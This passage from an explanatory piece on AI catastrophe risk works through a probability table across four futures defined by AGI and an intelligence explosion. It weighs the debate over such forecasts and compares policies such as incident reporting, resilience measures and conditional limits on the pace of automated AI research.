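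| Future | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI and an explosion | 0.30 | 20% | 6.0% |
| AGI but no explosion | 0.30 | 10% | 3.0% |
| An explosion but no AGI | 0.04 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Neither | 0.36 | 3% | 1.1% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 10.7% |

If this person became certain that neither event would happen, their estimate would fall from 10.7% to 3%. If they ruled out only AGI, it would fall to 4.2%, because an explosion would still have a 10% chance. The 3% has to include any catastrophe that prevents AGI, such as a nuclear war that ends AI research.

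The risk in the first row affects the total most. Doubling it from 20% to 40% raises the total to 16.7%, while doubling the risk in the last row from 3% to 6% raises the total only to 11.8%. But for someone who is sure that neither event will happen, only the last row counts, so doubling its risk doubles their total.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation as a basis for policy because nobody has anything for AI like the records of past car accidents that insurers use or the odds that poker players can work out. The AI Futures Project replies that skilled forecasters have also disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of death from nuclear war, and that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if we were safe. Both points are fair. If the 20% in the first row could be anything from 2% to 50%, the total could be anything from about 5% to 20%, so the 10.7% is not worth much as a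 prediction, and the table is more useful for finding out which disagreements matter.

### Policies for four futures

Narayanan and Kapoor call a policy "no regret" if it would help whatever happens with AI. Some other policies help mainly in one kind of future, and a few could do harm in another.

| Policy | Where it helps | Effect if neither event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of AI incidents | All four futures | Companies learn from one another's failures |
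| Safeguards against misuse, such as checks on DNA orders | All four futures | Attacks become harder |
| Resilience, such as better-protected hospitals and power grids | All four futures | Disasters of many kinds do less damage |
| Visibility into automated AI research | Mainly the two with an explosion | Companies do some extra paperwork |
| Limits on the pace of automated AI research | Mainly the two with an explosion | Useful inventions may arrive later |
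| Encouraging freely available models | Mainly the future with neither | Power is less concentrated, but very capable AI would be harder to control if it did arrive |

Governments have begun to require incident reports. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers. But Chan and colleagues think current rules don't make companies disclose enough about how they use AI in their own research. They suggest that companies report how much of the research AI does, how quickly their software is becoming more efficient, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. Independent inspectors could also work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear power stations.

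Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse limits on pace, such as the speed limits and pauses on Ord's list, for example by slowing down every company except one it favours.

A policy that helps in only a few futures can lower the total risk more than one that helps in all of them. On the numbers above, resilience measures that cut the risk by a tenth in every future would lower the total by about 1.1 percentage points. Limits on pace that cut the risk by a quarter, but only in the two futures with an explosion, would lower it by about 1.7 points. Someone certain that neither event will happen would expect no benefit from the limits, but would still expect resilience to lower the risk by 0.3 points.

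Since nobody can be certain, Chan and colleagues recommend preparing such measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges. For example, a legislature could pass limits now that take effect only if company reports show AI research speeding up beyond a set threshold. If no explosion happened, the limits would never apply, and the main burden would be the reporting.
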